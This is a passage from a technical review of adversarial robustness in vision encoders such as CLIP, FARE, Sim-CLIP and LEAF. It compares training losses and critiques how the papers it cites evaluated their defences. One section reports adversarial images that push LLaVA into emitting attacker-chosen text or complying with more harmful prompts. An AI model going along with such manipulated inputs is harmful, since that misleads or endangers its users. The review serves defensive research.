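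### Sim-CLIP and the choice of distance

Sim-CLIP replaces FARE's squared distance with a cosine loss. Hossain and Imteaj fine-tune the same encoder on ImageNet, also for two epochs with ten-step PGD. If c and p are the encoder's vectors for the clean and perturbed image, the loss is:

L = −½ [cos(p, stop(c)) + cos(c, stop(p))]

Here "stop" marks a stop-gradient. Hossain and Imteaj say that it prevents collapse, but their formula does not support the claim. The first term sends a gradient only through p, and the second only through c. The two gradients add up to exactly half the gradient of the ordinary cosine loss without a stop-gradient, and a constant encoder still minimises that loss. Sim-CLIP probably avoids collapse because it starts from a trained CLIP and fine-tunes it only briefly, at a low learning rate.

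FARE and Sim-CLIP are the nearest available test of Euclidean against cosine losses on CLIP, but they differ in other ways too:

| | FARE | Sim-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Squared Euclidean, on raw vectors | Cosine |
| Clean vector to match | The frozen original encoder's | The new encoder's own |
| Quantity the search maximises | The same squared distance | Classification loss on the true label |
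| Limit on changes of length | Yes | No |

The classification loss in the search is surprising, because Hossain and Imteaj describe their training as label-free.

In the Sim-CLIP paper's tests, Sim-CLIP does better than FARE. With both encoders trained and attacked at a radius of 4/255, LLaVA's COCO caption score was 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues measured only 40.9 for FARE at that radius. The two papers also report different clean scores for FARE, 119.4 in the Sim-CLIP paper and 102.4 in Schlarmann and colleagues' paper, so their results should not be combined.

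Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained both encoders from the official code at a higher image resolution and got the opposite ranking. The table gives caption scores averaged over COCO and Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The ensemble attack runs APGD against several reference captions, then attacks the images that withstood this again at higher numerical precision.

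| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 32.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

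FARE also leads on questions, with an average accuracy of 14.2% under the ensemble attack against 13.1% for Sim-CLIP, but Sim-CLIP is ahead on two of the four question datasets. Sim-CLIP is far behind on VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind people. This comparison provides no good evidence that the cosine is the better loss, and FARE's lead can't be attributed to the Euclidean distance because the methods also differ in other ways.

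### Why adversarial pretraining does better

The last two encoders in the table were pretrained on perturbed web images and their captions. Under the ensemble attack, AdvXLCLIP-L has three times FARE's caption score, and it also does better on clean images. It has the same ViT-L/14 size as CLIP and FARE, so its advantage does not come from a larger network.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to move away from CLIP's original vectors, which they say FARE and Sim-CLIP lack. FARE's loss does limit this freedom, but Sim-CLIP's loss contains no reference to the original encoder, so Sim-CLIP should have beaten FARE if this constraint were the main obstacle. The amount of adversarial training is at least as plausible an explanation, since two epochs on ImageNet are very little compared with pretraining on web data, and the experiment does not separate the two. Malik and colleagues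 also trained LLaVA around the large encoders, but it is unclear whether they did the same for FARE and Sim-CLIP, which they call plug-and-play baselines.

The type of data matters as well. AdvXL-H had similar pretraining, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. It scores 17 points below AdvXLCLIP-H on clean images and 11 points below under the ensemble attack. Fine-tuning for classification probably discards details that a caption needs. The ViT-B/16 encoder, which was trained only on ImageNet, does worse than FARE, though it is also a smaller network.

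Malik and colleagues propose a low-compute test for choosing an encoder before building a vision-language model around it. They train a single linear layer to map the encoder's vectors onto CLIP's, then attack zero-shot classification at a radius of 1/255. The large pretrained encoders kept much more of their accuracy than those trained only on ImageNet.

Adversarially training LLaVA itself helps only if its encoder is already robust. With the original CLIP, it lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the model with no robustness to the ensemble attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the caption score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the clean caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1. These gains required a frozen encoder, and the caption score under attack fell to 35.1 when training also updated the encoder.

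### Adding captions to the loss

DAFT keeps FARE's loss and adds the image's caption as a second target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, use the following loss for a perturbed image:

L = max(0, cos(wrong caption) − cos(correct caption) + 0.2) + 0.5 × FARE loss

Each cosine measures the similarity between the perturbed image and a caption. The caption term uses the wrong caption in the batch most similar to that image, and it reaches zero once the correct caption's cosine is at least 0.2 higher.

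They trained every method on COCO at 4/255. At a radius of 2/255, their ablation gave:

| Loss | Zero-shot accuracy | Caption score | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 33.7% | 30.1 | 24.2% |
| FARE only | 37.7% | 39.2 | 29.0% |
| Both (DAFT) | 38.9% | 41.5 | 30.1% |

Most of the robustness comes from FARE's term. Captions add one or two points but slightly lower clean performance. Zero-shot accuracy falls from 58.3% to 57.4% and caption score from 82.7 to 80.8, while the original CLIP scores 76.4% and 102.4 on the same measures. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the small gain over FARE is uncertain.

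One result is hard to reconcile with this ablation. Zero-shot accuracy under attack fell to 0.2% when the wrong caption was the least similar one in the batch. The paper's explanation is that the caption loss then becomes too easy and training stalls. But FARE's term alone gives 37.7%, so it should have kept training going unless it was left out.

DAFT's large lead over TeCoA is due in large part to the training data. On the same 11 datasets at 2/255, the ImageNet-trained encoders of Schlarmann and colleagues average 45.9% for FARE-4 and 41.7% for TeCoA-4. With COCO training, the averages fall to 37.7% for FARE and 26.9% for TeCoA. COCO has only 80 object categories, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, so a method that relies on labels, as TeCoA does, has much less to learn from.

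#### A distance penalty on top of a contrastive loss

Xing and colleagues use an objective closer to the one at the start of this reference, a contrastive loss plus a displacement penalty. Their method, AdvFLYP, perturbs a million web images so that CLIP confuses their captions, and trains the image encoder on them with CLIP's contrastive loss. It adds two distances between normalised vectors to this loss. The first is the displacement, and the second is the distance between the vectors that the encoder being trained and the original CLIP give the same perturbed image.

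| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| Contrastive and distances | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| Contrastive and output matching | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| All three | 55.84% | 37.74% |

Output matching uses KL divergence to penalise differences in the predicted match between images and captions. It provides the extra robustness, while the distances mainly preserve clean accuracy.

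This suggests that a displacement penalty adds little when the contrastive loss already uses perturbed images, but the test has two weaknesses. The original CLIP is not robust, so its vector for a perturbed image may be a poor target, and matching it could cancel some of the benefit of lower displacement. The penalty's strength is also unclear. The published formula divides the Frobenius norm of the whole batch's difference matrix by the batch size, while the pseudocode averages the distances of individual images. With 256 images at similar distances, the formula gives a penalty 16 times weaker. Xing and colleagues also did not tune the loss weights.

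### Making the text encoder robust

An attacker can also change the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAF, which applies FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder so that a caption with a few altered characters keeps nearly the same vector as the original. The paper limits how many characters the attack can insert, delete or replace.

Text does not change continuously, so PGD cannot search for the worst edit. LEAF instead works in two steps:

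1. Put a space at each of 50 random positions in turn, and keep the position that moves the vector furthest.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the one that moves the vector furthest.

During training, the search rejects edits that create new English words, since these could change the caption's meaning. Without this rule, the fine-tuned text encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% (with FARE's image encoder alone) to 65.5%.

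With FARE's image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, from 44.5% to 63.2% under a one-character attack. Clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. ImageNet accuracy also fell because the class descriptions pass through the text encoder, which LEAF changes. It dropped from 74.7% to 72.6% on clean images and from 47.6% to 46.0% under an image attack at 2/255.

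LEAF also shows that searching for a damaging edit works better than making a random one. A single random edit per caption improved accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points for the full search.

In image search on COCO, LEAF also helped when an attacker changed two characters of the query. With LEAF, the correct image came first for 40.2% of these queries, compared with 30.7% for the original CLIP. On unchanged queries, the figures were 48.7% with LEAF and 49.1% for the original CLIP.

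### Protecting a model without retraining it

Liu and colleagues' method, CRoPD, cleans the input to the pretrained model with the auto-encoder described earlier, without changing the model's weights. It trains the auto-encoder without access to the pretrained model, and then trains a new final layer for the task. The constant in their bound on the task's loss must cover everything that follows the auto-encoder's compressed vector, including the pretrained model. If that model is very sensitive, even a small change in the vector may do serious harm.

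CRoPD was tested on a vision model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, not on CLIP. The radius is 8/255 in both rows.

| Dataset | Clean: without and with CRoPD | 20-step PGD: without and with | AutoAttack: without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6%, 79.3% | 1.2%, 40.3% | 5.1%, 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.1%, 80.1% | 4.4%, 56.6% | 9.8%, 18.3% |

AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, so the 66.1% on CIFAR-10 is not a credible measure of robustness, and 40.3% is the better upper limit. On CIFAR-100, an auto-encoder trained only to rebuild images scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, so the adversarial contrastive loss added nothing there under that attack.

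Adversarially fine-tuning the whole model gives more protection than CRoPD. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the fully fine-tuned model kept 95.4% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 87.0% for CRoPD when its final layer also trained on perturbed images. On clean images, full fine-tuning reached 99.3% accuracy and CRoPD reached 96.4%.

### Attacks that still succeed

The ensemble attack at 8/255 lowers FARE's average caption score from 87.6 to 13.0. It also cuts the score of AdvXLCLIP-L, which is much more robust, by more than half.

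In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model produce chosen text, such as a link to a fraudulent website. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 attack steps per image on LLaVA. With the original CLIP, every attempt succeeded, even at a radius of 2/255. At 4/255, 2% of attempts succeeded against FARE-2 and none of 150 succeeded against FARE-4. But when Malik and colleagues doubled the radius to 8/255, targeted attacks mostly succeeded against FARE-4, while their own models resisted most of them.

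Images can also make a model more likely to follow harmful instructions. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on 40 harmful prompts, and it complied with 12 when it used the original CLIP and an unperturbed image. Under an attack with a radius of 16/255, it complied with 24 using the original CLIP and 15 using FARE-4. At 64/255, where the changes are easy to see, the counts were 36 and 23. They caution that stronger attacks of this kind may reveal less robustness.

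Some apparent defences fail when the attack changes. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TGA-ZSR, which trains CLIP to attend to the parts of an image that match its label, kept 37.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack at the same radius of 1/255. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to images protects LLaVA with the original CLIP even against an attacker who averages over many noisy copies, but not against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access to the system.

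Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the image and text encoders separately and did not test attacks that change both inputs at once. Such an attack could succeed even if each change alone would fail, because CLIP's answer depends on the angle between the image and text vectors, and an attacker could move both.

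## Is lower sensitivity what produces the gain?

Adversarial training makes an encoder less sensitive to small input changes and classifiers built on it more robust. The lower sensitivity may not be what makes them robust, because the same training also changes which features the encoder uses and how far apart it places the classes. In a large image classifier, lowering sensitivity directly, without adversarial examples, achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training did. In a self-supervised encoder, the closest equivalent method gave only a slight gain.

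### An experiment that would test the cause

A researcher could train several copies of an encoder on the same data, with different sensitivities but equal clean accuracy, and run the same attack on all of them. Lower sensitivity would explain the gain if robust accuracy rose as sensitivity fell, and if adversarial training gave no higher robust accuracy than another method that reached the same sensitivity.

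To test whether lower sensitivity produces the gain, an experiment would have to measure sensitivity relative to the distance between classes, because shrinking every representation lowers sensitivity without making a linear classifier more robust.

Equal clean accuracy does not ensure equal sensitivity. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and low loss at an input and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant there. Low sensitivity does not ensure robustness either, because a stable prediction can still be wrong. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) links the local Lipschitz constant directly to the stability of predictions, and to robustness only through that stability.

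In the closest controlled comparison, by Roth and colleagues, a Jacobian penalty made a supervised classifier as robust to PGD as adversarial training did. This report discusses no such comparison for a contrastive encoder trained with a consistency loss.

### Correlational evidence

*RobustBench* (2020), a public collection of robust models with a standard test, compares the local Lipschitz constants of several classifiers with their robust accuracy. The more robust models are clearly smoother, but they were trained with different methods, so something else about those methods could explain both properties.

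#### Similarity between clean and attacked representations

In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) compared the representations of clean and attacked images at each layer of ResNet-50 encoders. They trained the encoders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a contrastive loss, a contrastive loss that uses labels, or ordinary supervised learning.

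After ordinary training, the representations of clean and attacked inputs differed greatly, especially near the end of the network. Adversarial training made them much more similar under all three losses, although similarity still dipped in the middle layers of the contrastive encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels reduced this dip and made the network more robust.

Ghofrani and colleagues also increased the perturbation radius during training, which raised the similarity in later layers. They conclude that greater similarity improves robustness. However, they changed the training radius or the whole training method, and similarity was one of the things this affected, so the evidence that similarity itself matters is correlational.

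Their similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a set of images is arranged in two representations after subtracting the average of each, so it does not measure displacement either. If an attack moved every image's representation by the same large vector, CKA would still show perfect similarity.

One of their results shows how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained contrastive encoder on CIFAR-10, with a linear classifier trained on clean images. Clean accuracy was 70.1%.

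| ℓ∞ radius | Attack on the encoder's contrastive loss | Attack on the whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 69.1% | 36.9% |
| 8/255 | 65.9% | 11.9% |
| 16/255 | 49.8% | 0.3% |

At 8/255, the encoder withstands the kind of attack it was trained against, but an attacker who targets the classifier finds other perturbations that succeed. Low sensitivity to the training attack is therefore poor evidence of low sensitivity in the directions that change the label.

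#### Random noise on CLIP

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far random noise moves CLIP's representation of an image, as a fraction of the representation's length. They fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using one method with only clean images and three adversarial methods (FARE, TeCoA and PMG-AFT) with a radius of 1/255. PMG-AFT adds two terms to TeCoA that keep the fine-tuned encoder close to the original.

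The accuracies below are averages over 16 other datasets, under ten-step PGD at the same radius.

| Encoder | Response to random noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Highest | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned on clean images | Somewhat lower | 55.8% | 2.9% |
| FARE | Much lower | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| TeCoA | Lower than FARE | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | Lower than FARE | 42.3% | 28.8% |

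Adversarial fine-tuning reduced the response to noise by orders of magnitude, and Xing, Zhao and Sebe believe this reduction is the key mechanism behind the robustness. The ranking of the methods fits that explanation, but the methods also use different losses and targets, and their clean accuracy differs by up to 21 points. Fine-tuning on clean images also lowered the response to noise, but robustness barely improved.

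The noise measurement can even be misleading. With the original CLIP, small random noise moved the representations of attacked images less than those of clean images. An image can therefore seem stable because an attack has already succeeded on it.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe use this "false stability" in a defence that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Before classifying a suspicious image, the defence perturbs it by up to 4/255 to move its representation as far as possible from the original. Average accuracy under attack rose from 2.7% to 39.2%, although the encoder was as sensitive as before. The attacker did not know about the defence, and Xing, Zhao and Sebe outline an attack that might break it.

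### Penalising the gradient of a classifier

The evidence is stronger when researchers lower sensitivity deliberately and then test robustness. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that early attempts to do this by penalising input gradients had mixed results, but that its version is competitive with adversarial training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, ran a larger test on ImageNet. They penalised the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the input, using clean images only. For small perturbations, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can raise the loss by at most about ε times this norm.

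They used a Swin transformer, an attention-based image network, and compared three kinds of training under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial, at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The network, data and attack are the same, and the two robust models have nearly equal clean accuracy. Lowering the gradient is therefore enough to produce most of the gain in this setting. Adversarial training is still 4.5 points ahead at the largest radius, perhaps because the penalty controls the gradient only at the clean image.

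The result depends on the network's activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, clean accuracy fell sharply and robustness barely improved. When they used smooth units instead, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. Many of the contrastive encoders in the earlier comparisons are ResNets, which normally use ReLU.

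The penalty also does more than lower sensitivity. The gradient of the loss is the transposed Jacobian of the class scores multiplied by the error in the predicted probabilities. Training can shrink this gradient by making the scores less sensitive or by making correct predictions more confident.

A small gradient does not guarantee robustness. On an ordinary ResNet-50, ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of 10,000 images. The average gradient norm was 0.03 for those images and 3,021 for the rest. AutoAttack still reduced accuracy to zero, so those images were not robust. The network was probably so confident about them that PGD had almost no gradient to follow.

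### Spectral regularisation of the representation

A penalty on the classification loss needs labels, so it does not suit an encoder trained before anyone has chosen a task. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, limit sensitivity only up to the representation. They start from a lower bound on the ℓ2 size of any perturbation that changes a linear classifier's answer:

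smallest successful perturbation ≥ tolerance / largest spectral norm of the encoder's Jacobian nearby

The tolerance is the distance from the representation to the decision boundary, as in the margin condition. For the CLIP image with a tolerance of 0.079, no attack smaller than 0.158 could succeed if the spectral norm were at most 0.5 throughout the neighbourhood.

Finding the largest spectral norm in a neighbourhood is expensive, so Yang and colleagues simplify the target in three steps:

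1. Consider the Jacobian only at the input itself.
2. Replace its spectral norm with an upper bound, the product of the largest singular values of the layers' weight matrices.
3. Replace the product with the sum of the squared singular values, which is easier to optimise.

The final penalty is a constant times this sum of squares, excluding the classifier's layer. It needs neither adversarial examples nor labels, but it is only loosely related to the encoder's sensitivity. For example, if two layers have largest singular values of 1 and 4, the product of those values is 4 and the sum of their squares is 17. If both values are 2, the product is still 4 but the sum of squares is 8.

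The product of the layers' norms can be far higher than the network's Lipschitz constant. If one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of their norms is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise argues that large layer norms need not give an image network a large Lipschitz constant.

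#### Results on self-supervised and transferred encoders

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that matches the features of two views of an image while keeping different features uncorrelated. They applied the penalty during the last 100 of 1,000 epochs, then trained a linear classifier on the representations.

The penalty slightly increased clean accuracy and the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. Most of the benefit went to images that had been easiest to attack. Yang and colleagues describe the gain in robustness as limited.

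The gain was much larger for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. All versions reached about 96% clean accuracy, but it took substantially larger perturbations to change the answers of those pre-trained with the penalty. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness.

The transfer experiment holds the data, clean accuracy and attack nearly constant, so it is good evidence that the penalty caused the gain. It is weaker evidence that lower sensitivity caused it, because the penalty acts on the weights and the experiment measures distances to adversarial examples, not Jacobians. The attack uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so an attacker with full access might find smaller perturbations.

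An experiment on a toy problem with two inputs shows why the penalty should leave out the classifier. Penalising every layer mainly shrank the classifier's weights and hardly changed the decision boundary, while penalising only the encoder widened the margin.

### A Lipschitz penalty on random neighbours

In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen test a penalty on the encoder's outputs instead of its weights. They begin with a theorem that applies to any classifier. Suppose the encoder moves the representation of x by at most L times the size of any input change, and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of that representation. The combined model then gives the same answer for every input within ε/L of x.

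This follows directly from the Lipschitz inequality, since an input change of at most ε/L moves the representation by at most ε.

To encourage a small L, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training input x to get a neighbour y, and add this loss to the classification loss:

λ × max(0, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

The loss is zero if the encoder's outputs for x and y are at most L times as far apart as x and y themselves. The experiments used L = 0.032 and λ = 10. At L = 0, the loss is the squared displacement under noise, and the training curves for L = 0 and L = 0.032 were almost the same.

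The study trained small convolutional encoders with labels, froze them, and compared three classifiers: a linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises the margin) and a prototype classifier, which picks the class of the nearest stored example.

#### Results with the prototype classifier

On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20, while every model without the penalty was close to zero. The table adds results from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. Arrows point from the model without the penalty to the one with it. "Stretch" is the average ratio of output distance to input distance over the sampled pairs.

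| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation needed | Pairs that exceed L | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% → 98.1% | 1.57 → 2.93 | 25% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% → 76.5% | 0.194 → 0.194 | 95% | 0.081 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% → 67.2% | 0.387 → 0.414 | 55% | 0.041 |

The gain on MNIST came without a loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and did not change the perturbation needed to fool the model, although the model did better under PGD. The increase on Imagenette is within one standard deviation, and the Carlini-Wagner results for unpenalised models varied noticeably between runs.

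The theorem does not certify any of these models, because none of the encoders satisfies the requested bound. A higher λ enforces the bound more strictly but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 1 to 100 cut the stretch from 0.200 to 0.034 and clean accuracy from 78.1% to 67.0%. On MNIST, the same change cut the stretch from 0.049 to 0.021 and clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Attacking each of those MNIST models would come close to testing whether lower sensitivity produces the gain, but the main attack results use only λ = 10.

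#### How much the classifier matters

Changing the classifier had a large effect on robustness, even though it leaves the frozen encoder exactly as sensitive as before. On MNIST without the penalty, replacing the linear layer with prototypes raised the perturbation needed to fool the classifier from 0.91 to 1.57. Adding the penalty but keeping the linear layer raised it to 1.79, and doing both raised it to 2.93. Khan and colleagues conclude that the classifier mattered more than the penalty overall.

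The evidence for the other two classifiers on CIFAR-10 is unclear. The paper's results section reports the penalty clearly helped them at small radii, while its discussion says they did no better with it than without it.

The attacks also differed, since PGD maximised a different loss for the prototype classifier than for the other two. The choice of loss can greatly affect measured robustness. In preliminary tests, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the attack's loss, which made the models look much more robust than they were.

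#### Why this is indirect evidence about an adversarial penalty

Like the noise penalties discussed earlier, this penalty measures the encoder's average stretch, not its largest. For a roughly linear encoder with n inputs and k outputs, the average stretch is at most ‖J‖_F/√n, where ‖J‖_F is the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. The largest stretch is the Jacobian's spectral norm, which is at least ‖J‖_F/√k. The largest stretch is therefore at least √(n/k) times the average.

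The MNIST encoder has 784 inputs and 16 outputs, so its largest stretch is typically at least 7 × 0.028, or about 0.20. This is six times the requested bound, even though the average stretch is below the bound. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and 64 outputs, the same calculation gives at least 0.56, or about 17 times the bound.

An adversarial penalty searches for the direction with the largest stretch, so it could lower that stretch and improve the result on CIFAR-10, where the sampled penalty left it unchanged. The gain on MNIST does not show that lower sensitivity explains the robustness of adversarially trained contrastive encoders, because the small encoders tested were trained with labels and without adversarial perturbations.

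## How can a measured gain mislead, and what would guarantee robustness?

A measured gain can mislead because the training loss and the robust accuracy both depend on an attack, and a weak attack makes both look better than they should. One defence closely related to the consistency loss had a reported accuracy of 27.9% under attack, which fell to 0.6% when other researchers attacked it more thoroughly. A guarantee requires a different kind of method, either a network with a known Lipschitz constant or a model that averages its outputs over random noise. Both now certify a useful share of images, but against much smaller perturbations than the usual attack tests use.

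### Why a low training loss proves little

The consistency loss is meant to penalise the largest displacement within the radius, but training can only use the largest one that PGD finds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of networks with known Lipschitz constants, points out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The true worst case can stay the same when this bound falls, so limiting it would require lowering an upper bound instead.

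Training can lower both the loss and the measured displacement by making the encoder more stable or by making the worst perturbation harder to find. The second happens in gradient masking, where damaging perturbations still exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them.

For example, suppose an encoder maps a number x to a point on the unit circle, at an angle of 10x + 0.05 sin(2000x) radians. Moving x up to 0.1 away from zero can change the angle by about 1 radian, and the largest changes are near the two ends of that range. But the slope swings between −90 and 110, changing sign each time x moves by a few thousandths. A search that follows the gradient therefore wanders, because it moves outwards from only about 53% of points and back towards the centre from the rest. An attacker who ignores the gradient and tries x = 0.1 succeeds immediately.

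Gradients can also mislead by vanishing, as they did for the step-shaped encoder described earlier, or by changing at random when the model adds noise to its input.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained image classifiers on clean and perturbed images and penalised the distance between the logits for the two versions of each image. On ImageNet, they reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

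Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the defence again under the same threat model but ran PGD for many more steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The penalty had made the loss harder for a short attack to maximise, but adversarial images still existed for almost every input.

A second evaluation, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), was less negative. It found that adversarial logit pairing can provide some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had reported. Two variants that need less computation and penalise the logits of clean images merely made the attack's search harder.

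Logit pairing differs from a consistency loss on representations in two ways. First, a classifier can reduce the distance between logits by shrinking all of them, which leaves every prediction unchanged. An encoder with unit-length outputs cannot shrink its vectors, but it can get a similar effect by adding the same large vector to all its raw features. Second, logit pairing trains the final classifier along with the penalty, whereas the classifier that uses an encoder's outputs is usually trained later, and its decision boundaries may lie along directions that the training attack never tested. Neither difference protects a consistency loss from the original problem of a weak search for adversarial examples.

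### RUSH and the claim of natural robustness

Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022) argue in *RUSH* that contrastive learning makes an encoder robust without adversarial training. Contrastive learning brings the representations of similar inputs together, so they conclude that it reduces the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

Two augmented views of a photograph are similar in that they show the same thing, but they can be far apart in pixel values. Suppose two crops are 20 apart in ℓ2 distance and their representations are 0.2 apart, a ratio of 0.01. The same encoder could move the representation by 1 in response to an adversarial perturbation of length 1, a ratio 100 times larger. Training on the two crops does not prevent this, because the perturbation is not among the augmentations.

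Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their input distance measures differences in meaning, not in pixels. An attacker's limit applies to pixels, so to connect the two they would need to show that the encoder maps every small pixel change to a small change in meaning, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Their ablation also contradicts the claim. An ordinary SimCLR encoder with a linear classifier had 92.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% under twenty-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

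#### Where the 77.8% comes from

The full RUSH method adds random noise in training and testing. During pre-training, one of the two views gets uniform noise of up to ±0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The linear classifier then trains on noisy images, and at test time the prediction is a vote over 64 noisy copies of the input. Clean accuracy is 87.9%, and the headline robust accuracy is 77.8% under PGD at 8/255.

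That is higher than the 74% achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier, which Brau and colleagues still give as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10 in 2026. That classifier trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, whereas RUSH uses a ResNet-18 and no adversarial examples.

The RUSH paper's results suggest that the attack failed. All figures in this table are for the same method at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, apart from small differences between runs.

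| Attack on RUSH | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.5% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 78.0% |
| PGD, 80 steps | 78.3% |
| AutoAttack | 79.5% |
| PGD perturbations made for another adversarially trained classifier | 64.3% |
| PGD perturbations made for an ACL model | 62.3% |

More steps should not help the defender, and AutoAttack should do at least as much damage as PGD. The most informative results are in the last two rows, where perturbations that Pang and colleagues made for other models, without using RUSH's weights, did about 15 points more damage than an attack with full access. An attacker could use the transferred images, so RUSH's robust accuracy in this test is at most 62.3%. It would be lower if the attacker could choose the more damaging perturbation for each image.

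The effect of the noise level supports the same conclusion. With noise of up to 0.1, accuracy was 88.9% on clean images and 26.1% under PGD. With noise of up to 0.7, it was 85.5% and 85.0%, so the attack lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Strong noise may make a model more stable, but it also makes the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

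The contrastive encoder seems to tolerate random noise better than a supervised one. With the same noise throughout training and testing, the contrastive encoder had 87.8% clean accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the supervised one. This tolerance is useful for randomised smoothing, but it is not evidence that the contrastive encoder has a small Lipschitz constant.

### What a sound test includes

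An attack on the encoder alone measures how far the representation moves, a distance the consistency loss is supposed to reduce. Testing whether anyone can change the system's answer requires a separate attack on the whole system.

The choice of attack can determine the measured robustness even when the target is the encoder. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked a protected version of CLIP and measured the share of images whose representation kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the clean image's. At an ℓ2 radius of 8, the share was 79.8% under PGD and 5.4% under APGD. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this radius allows an average change of about 5/255 per pixel value.

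They then measured classification accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes under the same kind of attack, which targets the features instead of the class scores. Accuracy under APGD was 86.6% at a radius of 8 and 86.2% at 16, almost the same as at 0.5. A perturbation can turn the representation a long way without turning it towards another class, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who targets the classifier's decision.

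A sound evaluation of an encoder trained with a consistency loss would include these steps:

1. Attack the encoder with PGD and APGD from many random starts, and report the largest displacement found for each image.
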